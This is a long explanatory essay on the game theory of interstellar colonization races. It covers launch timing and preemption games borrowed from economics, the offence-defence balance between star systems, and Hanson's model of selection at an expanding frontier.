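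With the probes' mass included, gathering resources first becomes worthwhile for targets more than about 470 light years away. Including the 40-year delay as well raises that distance to about 2,400 light years, which is still small compared with the Milky Way. The weaker group could reduce both distances by sending its first few probes to nearby stars faster than 0.55c. With both corrections included and heat limiting its probes to γ = 12, the group that gathered first would reach a target 2 million light years away about 38,000 years before the richer group.

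As Sandberg says, the plan works only if the richer group makes a serious mistake. The richer group could send its own faster probes to the same nearby stars, claim them, and then launch toward the distant targets with even more energy. Expanding at 0.83c, it would cover more than three times the volume its rival could cover at 0.55c in the same time. It could even copy the plan after its rival launched. A probe takes 7.6 years to reach Proxima Centauri at 0.55c and 5 years at 0.83c, so the richer group would have about two and a half years to respond, provided it had not already used all its resources on distant targets.

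A group could make this mistake by planning as if it were alone. Sandberg shows that to finish settling a region as early as possible, a civilization should send slow probes to near targets and fast ones to far targets, so that they all arrive at the same time. In a race, that schedule leaves the nearest stars unclaimed for as long as the farthest, and a rival could use the nearest ones to power its next launch.

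*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a race between two groups. One sends a craft to Alpha Centauri, hoping to build a Dyson swarm there and expand from it. The other builds its swarm around the Sun first. The second group can launch probes to thousands of stars sooner, and it could also block the lasers that drive the first group's craft. The post expresses more doubt that any one group could get everywhere first if several already had Dyson swarms.

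### Imperfect engines, contested claims and unequal technology

Nobody knows how to convert arbitrary matter completely into energy. If only a fraction η of the mass that a group burns becomes launch energy, the formula changes to γ = 1 + η(1 − f)/f. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, releases about 0.375% of the fuel's mass as energy. A group that built probes from half its mass and burned the other half this way would launch them at less than 9% of the speed of light. The richer group would still win, because more mass per probe gives each probe more speed. Gathering resources before launching would also still work, but a group would have to expand about six times as far to reach the same γ as with complete conversion.

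If launches are powered by sunlight, a group's launch energy depends on how long it collects as well as on how much it owns. Armstrong and Sandberg's whole Dyson swarm would take 2.3 hours to power an antimatter launch. A group controlling four fifths of the swarm would take about 3 hours, and a group controlling the other fifth would take 11.5 hours. The richer group could still win by flying faster. If both flew at the speed limit, its head start would be less than nine hours, which small errors in speed could easily cancel.

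The weaker group's gains depend more heavily on the assumption that nobody can take a claimed target by force. A richer rival could try to seize the targets it lost to secrecy or luck. According to *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), an attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than an equally advanced defender. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* also predicts that developed star systems will be easier to defend than to attack, but suggests that new arrivals might be vulnerable for about 20 years. A weaker group that gathered resources for 12.5 years would hold newly reached stars within a few light years of a richer rival.

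A richer group can easily lose to a rival with better technology. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram machine travelling at 0.99c requires a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms with an antimatter rocket, or about 1.3 billion tonnes with a fusion rocket. A group with only fusion rockets would have to launch 400 billion times as much mass per target to match the speed of a rival with antimatter.

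## When does it pay to launch early?

A group that waits for technology to improve can launch faster probes, but waiting also gives its rivals time to launch. Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms deciding when to buy new equipment whose price is falling. In their models, fear of a rival can make firms buy years too soon. A race between probes differs because a later probe can overtake an earlier one, which limits how early the race would push groups to launch.

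### Firms that buy too soon

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modelled two competing firms deciding when to adopt a newly announced cost-cutting invention. The first to adopt it makes large profits at its rival's expense, but waiting may reduce the cost of the equipment and the changeover. Real firms sometimes wait a long time. The basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964, according to Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*.

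In what economists call a preemption game, each side wants to act just before the other. In an invented example, two firms each earn $4 million a year with their old equipment. If only one firm has the new equipment, it earns $10 million a year and its rival earns $2 million. If both have it, each earns $5 million. The equipment costs $150 million today, its price falls by about 10% a year, and the interest rate is 5%, so waiting a year to buy saves about 15% of the price.

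Once one firm (the leader) has bought, the other (the follower) can pick its best date without racing. Buying would add $3 million a year to the follower's profits, so it buys when 15% of the price has fallen to $3 million. That happens in year 20, at a price of $20 million. A leader that could count on the follower waiting until then would gain $6 million a year by buying, so its best date is year 13, at a price of $40 million. In today's money, after paying for the equipment, the leader would end up with $85 million and the follower with $74 million.

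Reinganum assumed that both firms commit to a date at the start, which lets the leader keep its advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) dropped this assumption in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Each firm would rather lead than follow, so if one plans to buy the technology in year 13, its rival does better to buy just before that. The first firm can foresee this and plan to buy earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier as long as leading is more profitable than following.

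It stops in year 4, when the equipment still costs $96 million and a few more years of high profits no longer justify the price. The leader and the follower each end up with $63 million. They would each have had $80 million if nobody had invented the equipment.

*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg 2016) tests this reasoning by dividing time into short periods. As the periods get shorter, the only equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's result, and each firm has an even chance of being the leader. Hoppe cites some evidence that real firms behave this way, from a study of American newspapers that were deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the surviving paper was less likely to buy.

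Fudenberg and Tirole found, however, that if leading brings only a small gain, both firms can wait and adopt late. Suppose the only firm with the new equipment earned $8 million a year instead of $10 million. Leading would then be worth at most $81 million, while waiting together until year 31 would give each firm $83 million, so neither would have a reason to adopt earlier.

Waiting can also produce a better product, which is closer to the situation with probes. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can keep improving a product before selling it. Sometimes the firms race. In other cases, one sells a simple version early, and the other sells a better version later and earns more. However, Hoppe reports a later result that, in a standard version of the model, the firms always race if improvement is free, and the later firm earns more only if development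 is expensive.

### The best launch date

A faster probe can take a whole target from one that left earlier, so latecomers have a bigger advantage in a probe race than in most markets. As an illustration, suppose that the fastest probe anyone can launch t years from now travels at

v(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/50)).

This gives 0.63c after 50 years, 0.86c after 100 and 0.98c after 200. The 50-year constant is invented, and nobody knows the real pace of progress. A probe launched in year t toward a target L light years away arrives in year t + L/v(t), where v is a fraction of c. As in the wait calculation, waiting another year is worthwhile if it shortens the flight by more than a year. For distant targets, launching at about t = 50 ln(L/50) gives the earliest arrival.

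| Distance (light years) | Best launch year | Speed at launch | Arrival year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 14 | 0.25c | 31 |
| 100 | 66 | 0.73c | 202 |
| 1,000 | 154 | 0.95c | 1,202 |
| 100,000 | 380 | 0.9995c | 100,430 |
| 1 billion | 841 | 0.99999995c | 1,000,000,891 |

The exact launch dates depend on the invented rate of progress, but their order does not. Under Heller's assumption of steadily growing launch energy, a group that can already reach 4.3% of the speed of light should wait 33 years to launch for Alpha Centauri. Extending the assumption gives waits of about 125 years for a target 100,000 light years away and 175 years for one a billion light years away.

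Now suppose that two groups have the same technology and resources, and that whoever first reaches a target 100,000 light years away takes all of it. One group plans to launch in year 1,000, to leave time for better designs and more thought. Its rival can win by launching in year 999. The first group can then move its launch to year 998, and so on, as with the two firms. But the dates stop moving at year 380, because a probe launched in year 379 would arrive after one launched in year 380.

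When only the order of arrival matters, launching a crude probe early does not help in a race for distant targets. Launching too early even gives the rival more time to launch. A probe that left in year 280 would reach the target in year 100,651, so a rival could launch as late as year 650 and still arrive at the same time.

The race stops groups from waiting past the best launch date. In this example, the group that wanted to launch in year 1,000 loses 620 years of preparation, which a lone civilization could have taken while giving up almost nothing. A group forced to hurry might send out probes that copy themselves less reliably, or set the probes' goals before its members have decided what they want.

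### When speed stops improving

The speed in the last row of the table has a Lorentz factor (γ) of more than 3,000, and heat would probably stop probes from going anywhere near that fast. If the limit were γ = 12, Sandberg's estimate for a one-metre cube, probes would reach it in year 283, and that would be the best launch date for all targets more than about 14,000 light years away. For a target a billion light years away, a probe launched one year earlier would arrive about 70,000 years later than one launched on that date.

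After year 283, nobody could overtake an earlier launch, so even a short delay could lose a target. The groups would therefore compete to reach top speed first. Patent races, where firms compete to make a discovery, can change in a similar way. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes drive its rivals out of a race, depending on whether a rival that has fallen behind can leap ahead. While probes are still improving, a later launcher can leap ahead easily, so an early launch toward a distant galaxy should deter nobody, though early claims could deter rivals at nearby targets. Once speed stops improving, a lead of a few weeks could persuade a rival that sending probes to the same galaxy would be a waste.

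A rival might still gamble that the leader's probes will be lost on the way, and Sandberg notes that such gambles make launching first more tempting.

### Why a weaker group might launch in secret

A group with more resources than its rival should launch early only if it expects further progress to add less speed than its extra resources already provide. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might therefore all wait for technological maturity, when more waiting would no longer make probes faster. But if everyone waits, the group with the most resources wins, so a weaker group might prefer to launch early and in secret.

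In the illustration, suppose a weaker group secretly launches in year 100 at 0.86c, while its rival waits until year 283 and launches at γ = 12. The weaker group's probes arrive first at every target within about 1,200 light years, and the rival overtakes them beyond that. If the secret launch is in year 200 instead, its probes arrive first at every target within about 5,500 light years, but neither secret launch secures another galaxy.

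The weaker group would also have to hide what its probes do on arrival. A probe launched in year 100 reaches a star ten light years away in about year 112. If its machines take 40 years to put the star's resources to use, astronomers at home might see the star dimming behind a Dyson swarm by about year 162. The rival could then launch probes at 0.96c, which would cut the weaker group's region to a radius of roughly 530 light years.

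The plan also depends on the rival mistakenly waiting until year 283 to claim stars whose best launch dates came much earlier. If the rival sent a probe toward each star on that star's best date, no earlier launch with the same technology could arrive sooner. Sandberg's argument for waiting is therefore sound for other galaxies but much weaker for nearby stars.

A group that isn't sure it has a rival can wait a little longer before launching. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, modelled competitors that enter a contest at random, secret times and reveal themselves only when they move. They found that this secrecy tends to reduce the losses from racing. The first move ends their game, so the result applies best to probes that nobody can overtake. Hoppe describes a similar result for firms that don't know how innovative their rivals are.

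### Nearby stars

It pays to launch early to nearby targets because probes can reach them in a reasonable time without being very fast, and the targets provide energy for later launches. Sandberg calculates that the radius of the region a group must harvest to reach a given speed grows only as the cube root of γ − 1. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 12 multiplies the radius by about 2.2. Even at γ = 100 million, where collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create new particles, the radius would be only 464 times that for γ = 2.

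In Sandberg's example of a race to targets 200 light years away, the group needs one solar system's worth of energy to reach γ = 2 and can gather it within about 4 light years. It can gather enough for γ = 12 within about 9 light years. In the illustration, the best launch date for a star 9 light years away is year 21. An early race would therefore concentrate on the dozen or so nearest stars. Whoever claimed them would have more energy for the distant launches centuries later, but the extra energy would stop adding speed once probes reached their limit.

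### Fear of being shut in

A group may also launch early because it fears that a rival will soon stop it from launching. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance each year of closing off access to space. A group that waits 14 years for the best date to launch to Proxima Centauri has an 87% chance of still being able to launch. If it waits 380 years for a target 100,000 light years away, the chance falls to 2%. Almost any probe launched now would then be better than an ideal one planned for later, unless the group that closed off space also expanded and overtook it. Armstrong and colleagues expect threatened groups to flee or expand in every direction, and the threat gives them a reason to do so soon.

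*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a company could gain that kind of control inside the Solar System by starting a Dyson swarm under cover of asteroid mining. The post estimates that the swarm's collecting area would grow about eightyfold in the first four years. If the company started with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also shade its rival's collectors by building its own closer to the Sun.

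The post gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide the project, and even then not for long. A commenter argues that closing the technological gap would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret. Another expects that because a year's delay would be ruinous, every group with self-copying machines would start expanding immediately, and no group would get a year's lead.

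A more immediate fear is losing access to orbit. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. A rival that doubted that restraint would have a reason to launch its own machines early, even if they were crude.

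### Sharing a target or taking all of it

The pressure to hurry in a race also depends on what the latecomer gets. Suppose two groups can each launch toward a galaxy on the best date or a thousand years later. The whole galaxy is worth 100 to a group that launches on the best date, and waiting makes whatever a group wins 10% more valuable.

If the first arrival takes everything, each group does best to launch on the date that gets it there soonest, whatever the other does. If late arrivals still get a share, a delay can matter much less. For example, two groups might land at opposite edges of the galaxy, 100,000 light years apart, and spread toward each other at nearly the speed of light. A group that arrives a thousand years late would lose only about 500 light years of territory, or 1% of its half.

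| What the groups do | First arrival takes all | Late arrivals get a share |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch on the best date | 50 each on average | 50 each |
| One launches on the best date, the other waits | 100 for the one that launches, 0 for the one that waits | 50.5 for the one that launches, 54.5 for the one that waits |
| Both wait | 55 each on average | 55 each |

When rival groups share the galaxy, each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so there is no race. Waiting is better as long as the extra thousand years add more than about 1% to the value of what the group wins. This resembles Fudenberg and Tirole's case of firms that wait together because going first gains them little.

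But the groups might not land at opposite edges. If both scattered landing sites about 10,000 light years apart, they would fill the galaxy about ten times as fast, and a thousand-year delay would shrink the latecomer's share by about a tenth. The group that waited would then get 49.5, slightly less than if it had launched on the best date.

Alien rivals would start from somewhere else, so they and we would each reach different parts of the universe first. Two civilizations a billion light years apart that expand at nearly the speed of light meet in the middle. If one starts a thousand years late, the meeting point moves 500 light years toward the late starter, a millionth of the distance it covers. Sandberg advises a civilization that expects alien rivals to concentrate on targets at about the typical distance between civilizations, since nearer targets hold few resources and aliens will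 probably have claimed those farther away. Alien rivals therefore affect where a group should send its probes but give it almost no reason to launch early.

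## Would the first to arrive keep what it claims?

Reaching a star or galaxy first is worth little if a latecomer can take it by force. In the example of a galaxy that gains 10% in value for a group that waits a thousand years, suppose the first to land keeps the galaxy with probability p, and otherwise a latecomer seizes it without any loss. Launching on the best date is then worthwhile only if p is above about 55%. Below that, each group does better to wait and fight rather than hurry.

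Military theorists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that this balance is specific to a pair of rivals and a territory, so one figure cannot cover all of space. The distance between the rivals and the age of the colony matter most.

### How distance helps the defender

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with mature technology and the energy of all its stars. He concludes that an attacker could cripple a careless defender but would almost never wipe out a prepared one. Explaining the argument, Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours lists the three kinds of weapon that matter: laser beams, projectiles that travel at nearly the speed of light, and ships that stop and land an invasion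 force.

A projectile can steer towards its target, but the light from its launch arrives first and gives the target a warning. For a projectile that travels a distance L at speed v, the longest possible warning is L/v − L/c, the same formula as for the maximum catch-up window. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 0.9c would give up to about 280,000 years' warning, while one launched at 0.99c from a star ten light years away would give up to 37 days.

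The defender can use that time to push the projectile off course. A one-tonne projectile at 0.9c carries as much energy as 28 billion tonnes of TNT, but a sideways push of about 3 metres per second, a year before impact, makes it miss by 100,000 kilometres. A perfectly aimed beam of light could deliver that push with one fifty-millionth of the projectile's energy. Most of a real beam would miss at that range, and the projectile could steer back, but the defender can waste a great deal of energy before it uses as much as the attacker.

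A laser beam arrives without warning, but nobody can steer it after firing. Attackers ten light years away would aim by light that was ten years old, and their beam would take another ten years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second at the start of those 20 years could be some 600 million kilometres from where they expected it, about four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Wiblin therefore recommends that defenders live in billions of moving habitats that carry their own fusion fuel. Millidge compares bombarding such a civilization to trying "to punch holes in a fog".

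Invasion ships have to brake, and their exhaust shows the defender where they are. They also have to carry the fuel for braking, as Millidge notes in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The first settlers needed braking fuel too, but they faced no defenders.

An attacker would also have to wait to learn whether it had succeeded. From 100 light years away, it would see the result of a laser strike 200 years after firing. If rebuilding takes 40 years, the same time as putting a new system's resources to use, the defenders could have rebuilt before the attacker saw the damage. Within 20 light years, an attacker could see the damage and hit the system again before repairs were finished.

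### Destroying the prize

Sandberg treats claims as safe because of the owner's threat to destroy its resources, and the attacker's payoff shows when that threat works. Suppose the resources are worth V, conquest costs the attacker C, and the defender destroys everything with probability q. The attacker can expect to gain

(1 − q)V − C.

If the defender is certain to destroy everything, the attacker gains nothing and loses what it used up in the attack. If conquest uses up a tenth of what the resources are worth, the threat to destroy them deters an attack only if the attacker thinks the defender is at least 90% likely to carry it out.

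A defender that is about to lose everything can credibly threaten to destroy the system's resources, because it would lose nothing more by doing so. The attacker can weaken this threat by offering to leave the defender a tenth of the system, so that the defender has something to lose. Defenders could respond by building machines that would destroy the resources regardless of any offer, though this works only if attackers know about the machines.

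Destroying a star is also very hard. At its present output, the Sun would take about 15 trillion years to radiate away all its mass. A group that could not freely convert matter into energy could wreck its own Dyson swarm but would leave the star and most of the planets for the attacker. Sandberg's threat therefore protects highly developed systems much better than it protects new colonies.

### The first years after landing

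A group that has just landed may own only a 30-gram machine that copies itself on an asteroid. Stone, who wrote the forum post about three stages of competition for the long-term future, expects the eightyfold growth in solar collectors over four years to reach 150-fold after five. At that pace, a group with a year's lead would have roughly three times as much industry as a rival that landed with the same equipment. A month's lead would give it only about 10% more.

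A rival that arrives late can compensate by landing more machines. It would need about three times as many to cancel a one-year lead, which is feasible, and 150 times as many to cancel a five-year lead. Once probes have reached their top speed, launching a few weeks before a rival might therefore be enough to reach a star first but not to keep it.

The rival could also send some of its craft without brakes, so that they hit at full speed. A 30-gram object that hits an asteroid at 0.9c releases as much energy as 830,000 tonnes of TNT, enough to destroy any small base. The first group's best protection is to scatter copies over many asteroids before the rival arrives, because the rival has to find each copy before it can hit it. Stone expects fights between spacecraft to strongly favour the attacker during these first 20 years or so.

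### Is a Dyson swarm safe?

A complete swarm gives its owner enough power to destroy almost anything that tries to land. It is also a very easy target for a neighbour with its own swarm, because it has to stay close to its star, and the neighbour can predict where the star will be.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan turns half of Mercury into thin solar collectors. Vaporizing that much rock takes about 1.7 × 10³⁰ joules. A neighbour that turned a third of a Sun-like star's light into a laser beam could deliver that energy in less than four hours, or in about a day and a half if the collectors reflected nine tenths of the light. Stone suggests surrounding the system with debris to absorb the start of an attack and give warning. But the debris would vaporize too, so it would need as much mass as the swarm to absorb the same energy. Collectors that could turn edge-on to the beam within minutes would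 be a better defence.

The attacker would still have to send machines to take the star, and survivors might rebuild before they arrived. The attacker's swarm would be as exposed to a beam as the defender's, so Wiblin recommends keeping hidden weapons that could strike back after a surprise attack. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) doubted that such deterrence could work in space, because objects such as asteroids could strike from any direction and leave the victim unable to retaliate or identify the attacker. This argument applies best to people who live on planets. Scattered habitats could survive to strike back, and the victims could tell which direction a laser beam came from.

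To become hard to destroy, the owners need energy that doesn't depend on staying near the star. Removing a hundredth of Jupiter's mass would take three to nine years of the swarm's output, depending on efficiency. Fusing the hydrogen in that material could replace all the Sun's light for about 700,000 years. Building enough reactors and habitats to use it would probably take much longer, and nobody has a good estimate of how long. Stone expects at least a century between a system's first swarm and large-scale mining of the star itself.

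### A formal model and two guesses

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a mathematical reason why young colonies might be easier to conquer than old ones. It uses contest success functions, which turn each side's investment into a probability that the attack succeeds. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment helps the attacker when both sides have invested little and helps the defender when both have invested a lot.

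An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a system has ten weak points, and each side finds each of them independently with probability p, which rises as both sides spend more. The attacker wins if it finds at least one that the defender has missed. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰,

which is about 9% when p is 1%, 94% when p is 50%, and 9% again when p is 99%. When neither side knows much, the attacker rarely finds a way in, and when both know nearly everything, the defender has already closed most of the gaps. Whether wars between star systems follow the same pattern is a guess, because neither of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models involves interstellar distances.

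Stone guesses that when two systems with Dyson swarms fight, defence has an advantage of about 5 to 1, and perhaps as much as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defender could use a fifth of its swarm to hold off the entire swarm of an equal attacker. Stone gives reasons for expecting defence to win but doesn't calculate the ratio. The ratio looks too high for a swarm that has no protection against a surprise beam.

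Even if the ratio is right, a system is safe only from rivals of similar size. An attacker that controlled more than five stars could overwhelm a single system, and might gain from it. If it used the output of six stars for a million years, it would use six million years of one star's light to win a star that could shine for billions. By contrast, Millidge expects wars between equal galaxies to last for millions or even billions of years and to do permanent damage to both sides.

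The other guess comes from a reply to *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, because a group that reaches some resources first could protect them with a small fraction of what it owns. The commenter's main doubt is that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge, which is the weakness of the Dyson swarm. The 80% estimate would be too high for newly landed probes.

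### Attackers who don't want the resources

Most arguments for peace assume that an attacker wants to own what it conquers. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with other goals, and Millidge for those with an ideological hatred of the defender. A defender's threat to destroy everything in a galaxy would not deter an attacker that only wanted to keep the defender out of it, because the destruction would satisfy that attacker. The threat might deter the rivals in Carlsmith's talk, who have locust-like values and prize expansion for its own sake, because they would still want captured stars as fuel for further launches.

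Another reply to Carlsmith's talk raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, no colony could defend itself, however old or well armed.

### How much of a head start is enough?

These estimates suggest that a lead of weeks secures almost nothing, while a lead of five years protects a colony against a rival that lands with similar equipment. A lead of several decades gives the colony time to finish a swarm that can stop later landings. Protection against an equally developed neighbour probably takes a century or more, because the owners have to spread out first.

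Small differences in speed often produce leads that long in distant galaxies. In the earlier example, the group with 1% more mass than its rival would arrive about 3,800 years ahead. That would be enough time to secure the stars around its landing sites, although its descendants might not have reached the far side of the galaxy. If both groups travel at the highest possible speed, they might land within weeks of each other, and force could then decide who keeps the galaxy.

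Claims near the Solar System would be the hardest to hold. If a weaker group reached Proxima Centauri first while its richer rival built a Dyson swarm around the Sun, the rival could launch a projectile at 0.99c, and the colony would have only 15 days' warning. The rival would see the result eight and a half years after launch and could strike again before the colony had finished a swarm of its own.

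## What behaviour does a fast frontier select for?

The probes that claim a distant star may be the thousandth generation since the first launch, and the group that made that launch could not control them. Robin Hanson argued that their behaviour is still predictable, because the fastest lineages hold the frontier. Behaviour that makes a lineage fast therefore becomes common there, whatever the first launchers intended.

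Hanson (1998) studied this question in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, mainly to help the search for alien civilizations. Astronomers had been relying on their own sense of what an advanced society would want. Michael Papagiannis, for example, thought that only civilizations that outgrew their appetite for material growth would survive, and that the galaxy would fill with stable and ethical ones. Hanson wanted a prediction that depended less on anyone's preferences. Civilizations that give up growth may well outlast the others, as Papagiannis expected, but a single lineage that keeps expanding will reach the empty stars before them. Hanson credited the basic idea to a comment by Carl Feynman.

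### Hanson's model

In the model, each probe founds a colony at its target, and after some years the colony launches a new generation of probes. Each hop is much longer than the distance between neighbouring targets, but the whole expansion takes a great many hops.

Besides the rule that the first to land owns a target, Hanson assumes that colonies' values differ or can change from one generation to the next, and that each colony is free to act on its own. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, so nobody can overtake the frontier with a better design, and that other expanding civilizations are far enough away for selection to take effect before the waves meet.

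A colony that has grown for s years has resources R, after paying for its launchers. Each probe costs C, so the colony can launch N = R/C of them. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy some on the way. Let A be the number of probes that must leave for one, on average, to survive a flight of x light years. A colony then founds

G = N/A = R/(CA)

new colonies. One generation takes T = s + x/v years, where v is the speed of the probes, and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T.

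If G is below 1, the lineage shrinks with every hop and dies out. If G is above 1, it has resources to spare, so some of its members could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still grow in number. Those members would pull ahead of the rest and become the new frontier. The frontier is stable only when nobody can do this any more, which means that its colonists choose the stay, the distance, the speed and the toughness of their probes so as to

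maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

At the maximum, G is exactly 1, because any surplus would have gone into moving faster. N then equals A, and on average only one of the probes that leave a colony survives to found another. Each colony grows enormously but loses nearly all of its probes on the way to new targets, much as a plant scatters thousands of seeds to replace itself once.

### A worked example

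The following numbers are invented to illustrate the condition. A colony's resources grow as R = (s/1 year)¹⁰, each probe uses one unit of resources, and probes fly at 0.9c. About 63% of the remaining probes are lost every 10 light years, so A = e^(x/10).

Setting G = 1 gives s¹⁰ = e^(x/10), so a colony that stays s years can hop 100 × ln s light years. The time the lineage needs for each light year is

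T/x = s/(100 ln s) + 1/0.9.

The second term is the flight, which the colony cannot shorten. The first is smallest when s = e, or about 2.7 years, which makes the best hop 100 light years. The colony launches about 22,000 probes, one survives, and the frontier moves at 0.88c, slightly slower than the probes.

| Stay (years) | Probes launched | Longest hop with G = 1 (light years) | Average speed | Years behind the fastest lineage after 100,000 light years |
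|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58 | 41 | 0.871c | 980 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 69 | 0.877c | 170 |
| 2.7 | 22,000 | 100 | 0.879c | 0 |
| 5 | 9.8 million | 161 | 0.876c | 390 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 230 | 0.866c | 1,600 |

The differences in speed are tiny, but they add up over a thousand hops, and a lineage that arrives centuries late finds the good targets taken.

Colonists could also break the balance between growth and loss. Suppose they keep the hop at 100 light years but stay three years. They launch 59,000 probes, of which 2.7 survive on average, so the lineage multiplies quickly but falls another 103 days behind at every hop. If they leave after two and a half years instead, they gain 80 days per hop, but fewer than half of the colonies replace themselves. After ten hops, about one colony remains for every 4,300 that started.

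Hanson's calculation treats the frontier as flat. A real frontier would be spherical, so each generation would have a larger area to fill. At 10,000 light years from home, a shell 100 light years farther out is 2% larger, and each colony would need an average of 1.02 successors to keep the frontier equally crowded. Colonists would therefore stay a little longer and travel a little more slowly than the flat calculation implies.

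### Tough probes and late departures

If the loss rate per light year is constant, halving it replaces A with its square root. Hanson concludes that a trillion ordinary probes are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. In the example, 148 probes with half the loss rate would do as well as 22,000 ordinary ones, so it would be worth spending up to 148 times as many resources on each. A frontier lineage should therefore put a lot of effort into shielding and reliability.

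If a colony's resources doubled every month and never slowed down, the colonists would do best to keep waiting rather than launch as soon as they could build a few probes. Under the example's loss rate, each doubling of the fleet extends its range by another 6.9 light years, so the tenth month of waiting adds as much distance as the second. Growth also takes some time to begin after each landing, and longer hops mean fewer of these delays per light year. The colonists would have a reason to leave only when growth slows and another month of waiting adds less distance than the months before it did on average.

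Hanson applied this model to the Solar System. If the first colonists already behaved like those at the frontier, they would not leave in earnest until economic growth here had slowed, but growth has sped up over human history. Hanson estimates that the world economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution and might one day double every two weeks. The model is a weak guide to the first launches, though, because it leaves out improvements in technology and rivals starting from the same place, both of which affect when it is worth claiming the nearest stars.

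### Falling behind

Luck and small errors will push most lineages back from the leading edge, and nearly all of the colonized region will eventually lie far behind it. To predict how the lineages that fall behind would behave, Hanson assumed that they inherit the preferences of their ancestors, all of whom once kept up with the frontier.

The laggards' problem is that many targets ahead of them already have owners. If Q is the chance that a surviving probe finds its target free, the value U of founding a colony at a given place and time is

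U = the largest possible value of G × Q × U′,

where U′ is the value of a colony one generation later. Colonists choose their stay, distance, speed and toughness to make this product as large as possible, knowing that others are doing the same.

As the region fills up, each generation stays longer at its targets. If the toughness of the probes is fixed, it launches more of them and they fly more slowly. Colonists settle for poorer targets and put more resources into finding out which are still free. Their lineages become more numerous and fall still farther behind the frontier. They are nevertheless patient, in that they value a return in a million years as highly as one tomorrow, provided that returns keep pace with the frontier.

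In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about human descendants a million years from now, Hanson predicts that laggards would enjoy risk. Those sure to lose at a medium speed would rather gamble on a design that might be much faster or much slower. He also suggests that long competition could favour cooperation within a family of colonies. The family would hold a long strip of space ending at the frontier, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same star. Families that did this well would gradually take over more of the frontier.

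Life at the edge would still be poor, by design. Colonies would spend almost nothing on luxuries and take no care of a place they were about to leave. Hanson thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in their lives, as people in hard conditions always have. He insists that he is forecasting this future, not recommending it.

### What a passing wave leaves

Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever supports rapid growth, such as asteroids with good materials and plenty of sunlight. In his example, colonists leave once their resources take longer than about 69 days to double. By one estimate, a Dyson swarm around the Sun could grow eightyfold in four years, which means doubling about every eight months. The colonists in his example would therefore leave such a star long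 before they had captured much of its light.

Laggards accept sites with slower growth, but they skip any site where growth is too slow to ever help them catch up. If launching probes also uses up the best local resources, those who remain want to leave as soon as possible. The result is a large quiet region with abandoned sites, much unused matter and a few stars that nobody ever reached. Hanson's model does not estimate what share of the resources is burned.

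Hanson thought this could explain why the sky looks empty. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that matter around each one intercepts less than 1% of the star's light. That is surprising if civilizations settle down and use everything they can, but less so if colonists passed through long ago, took what grew quickly and moved on.

If that happened, astronomers might see a distant wall of fresh colonization. Near the Earth, there should be fewer fast-growth resources than ordinary physical processes would produce, with old mines, launchers and wrecked probes in their place. In 1998, Hanson noted that nobody had found such things, but nobody had ruled them out either. The quiet region could therefore explain the empty sky, but there is little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that nobody ever came.

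More recently Hanson has favoured the simpler explanation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control. They treat the absence of such changes around us as a sign that no grabby civilization has arrived yet, though they allow that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. They still use the selection argument as a reason to expect some civilizations to keep expanding, but in this model the region behind the frontier looks busy rather than abandoned.

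### Later waves and people who stay

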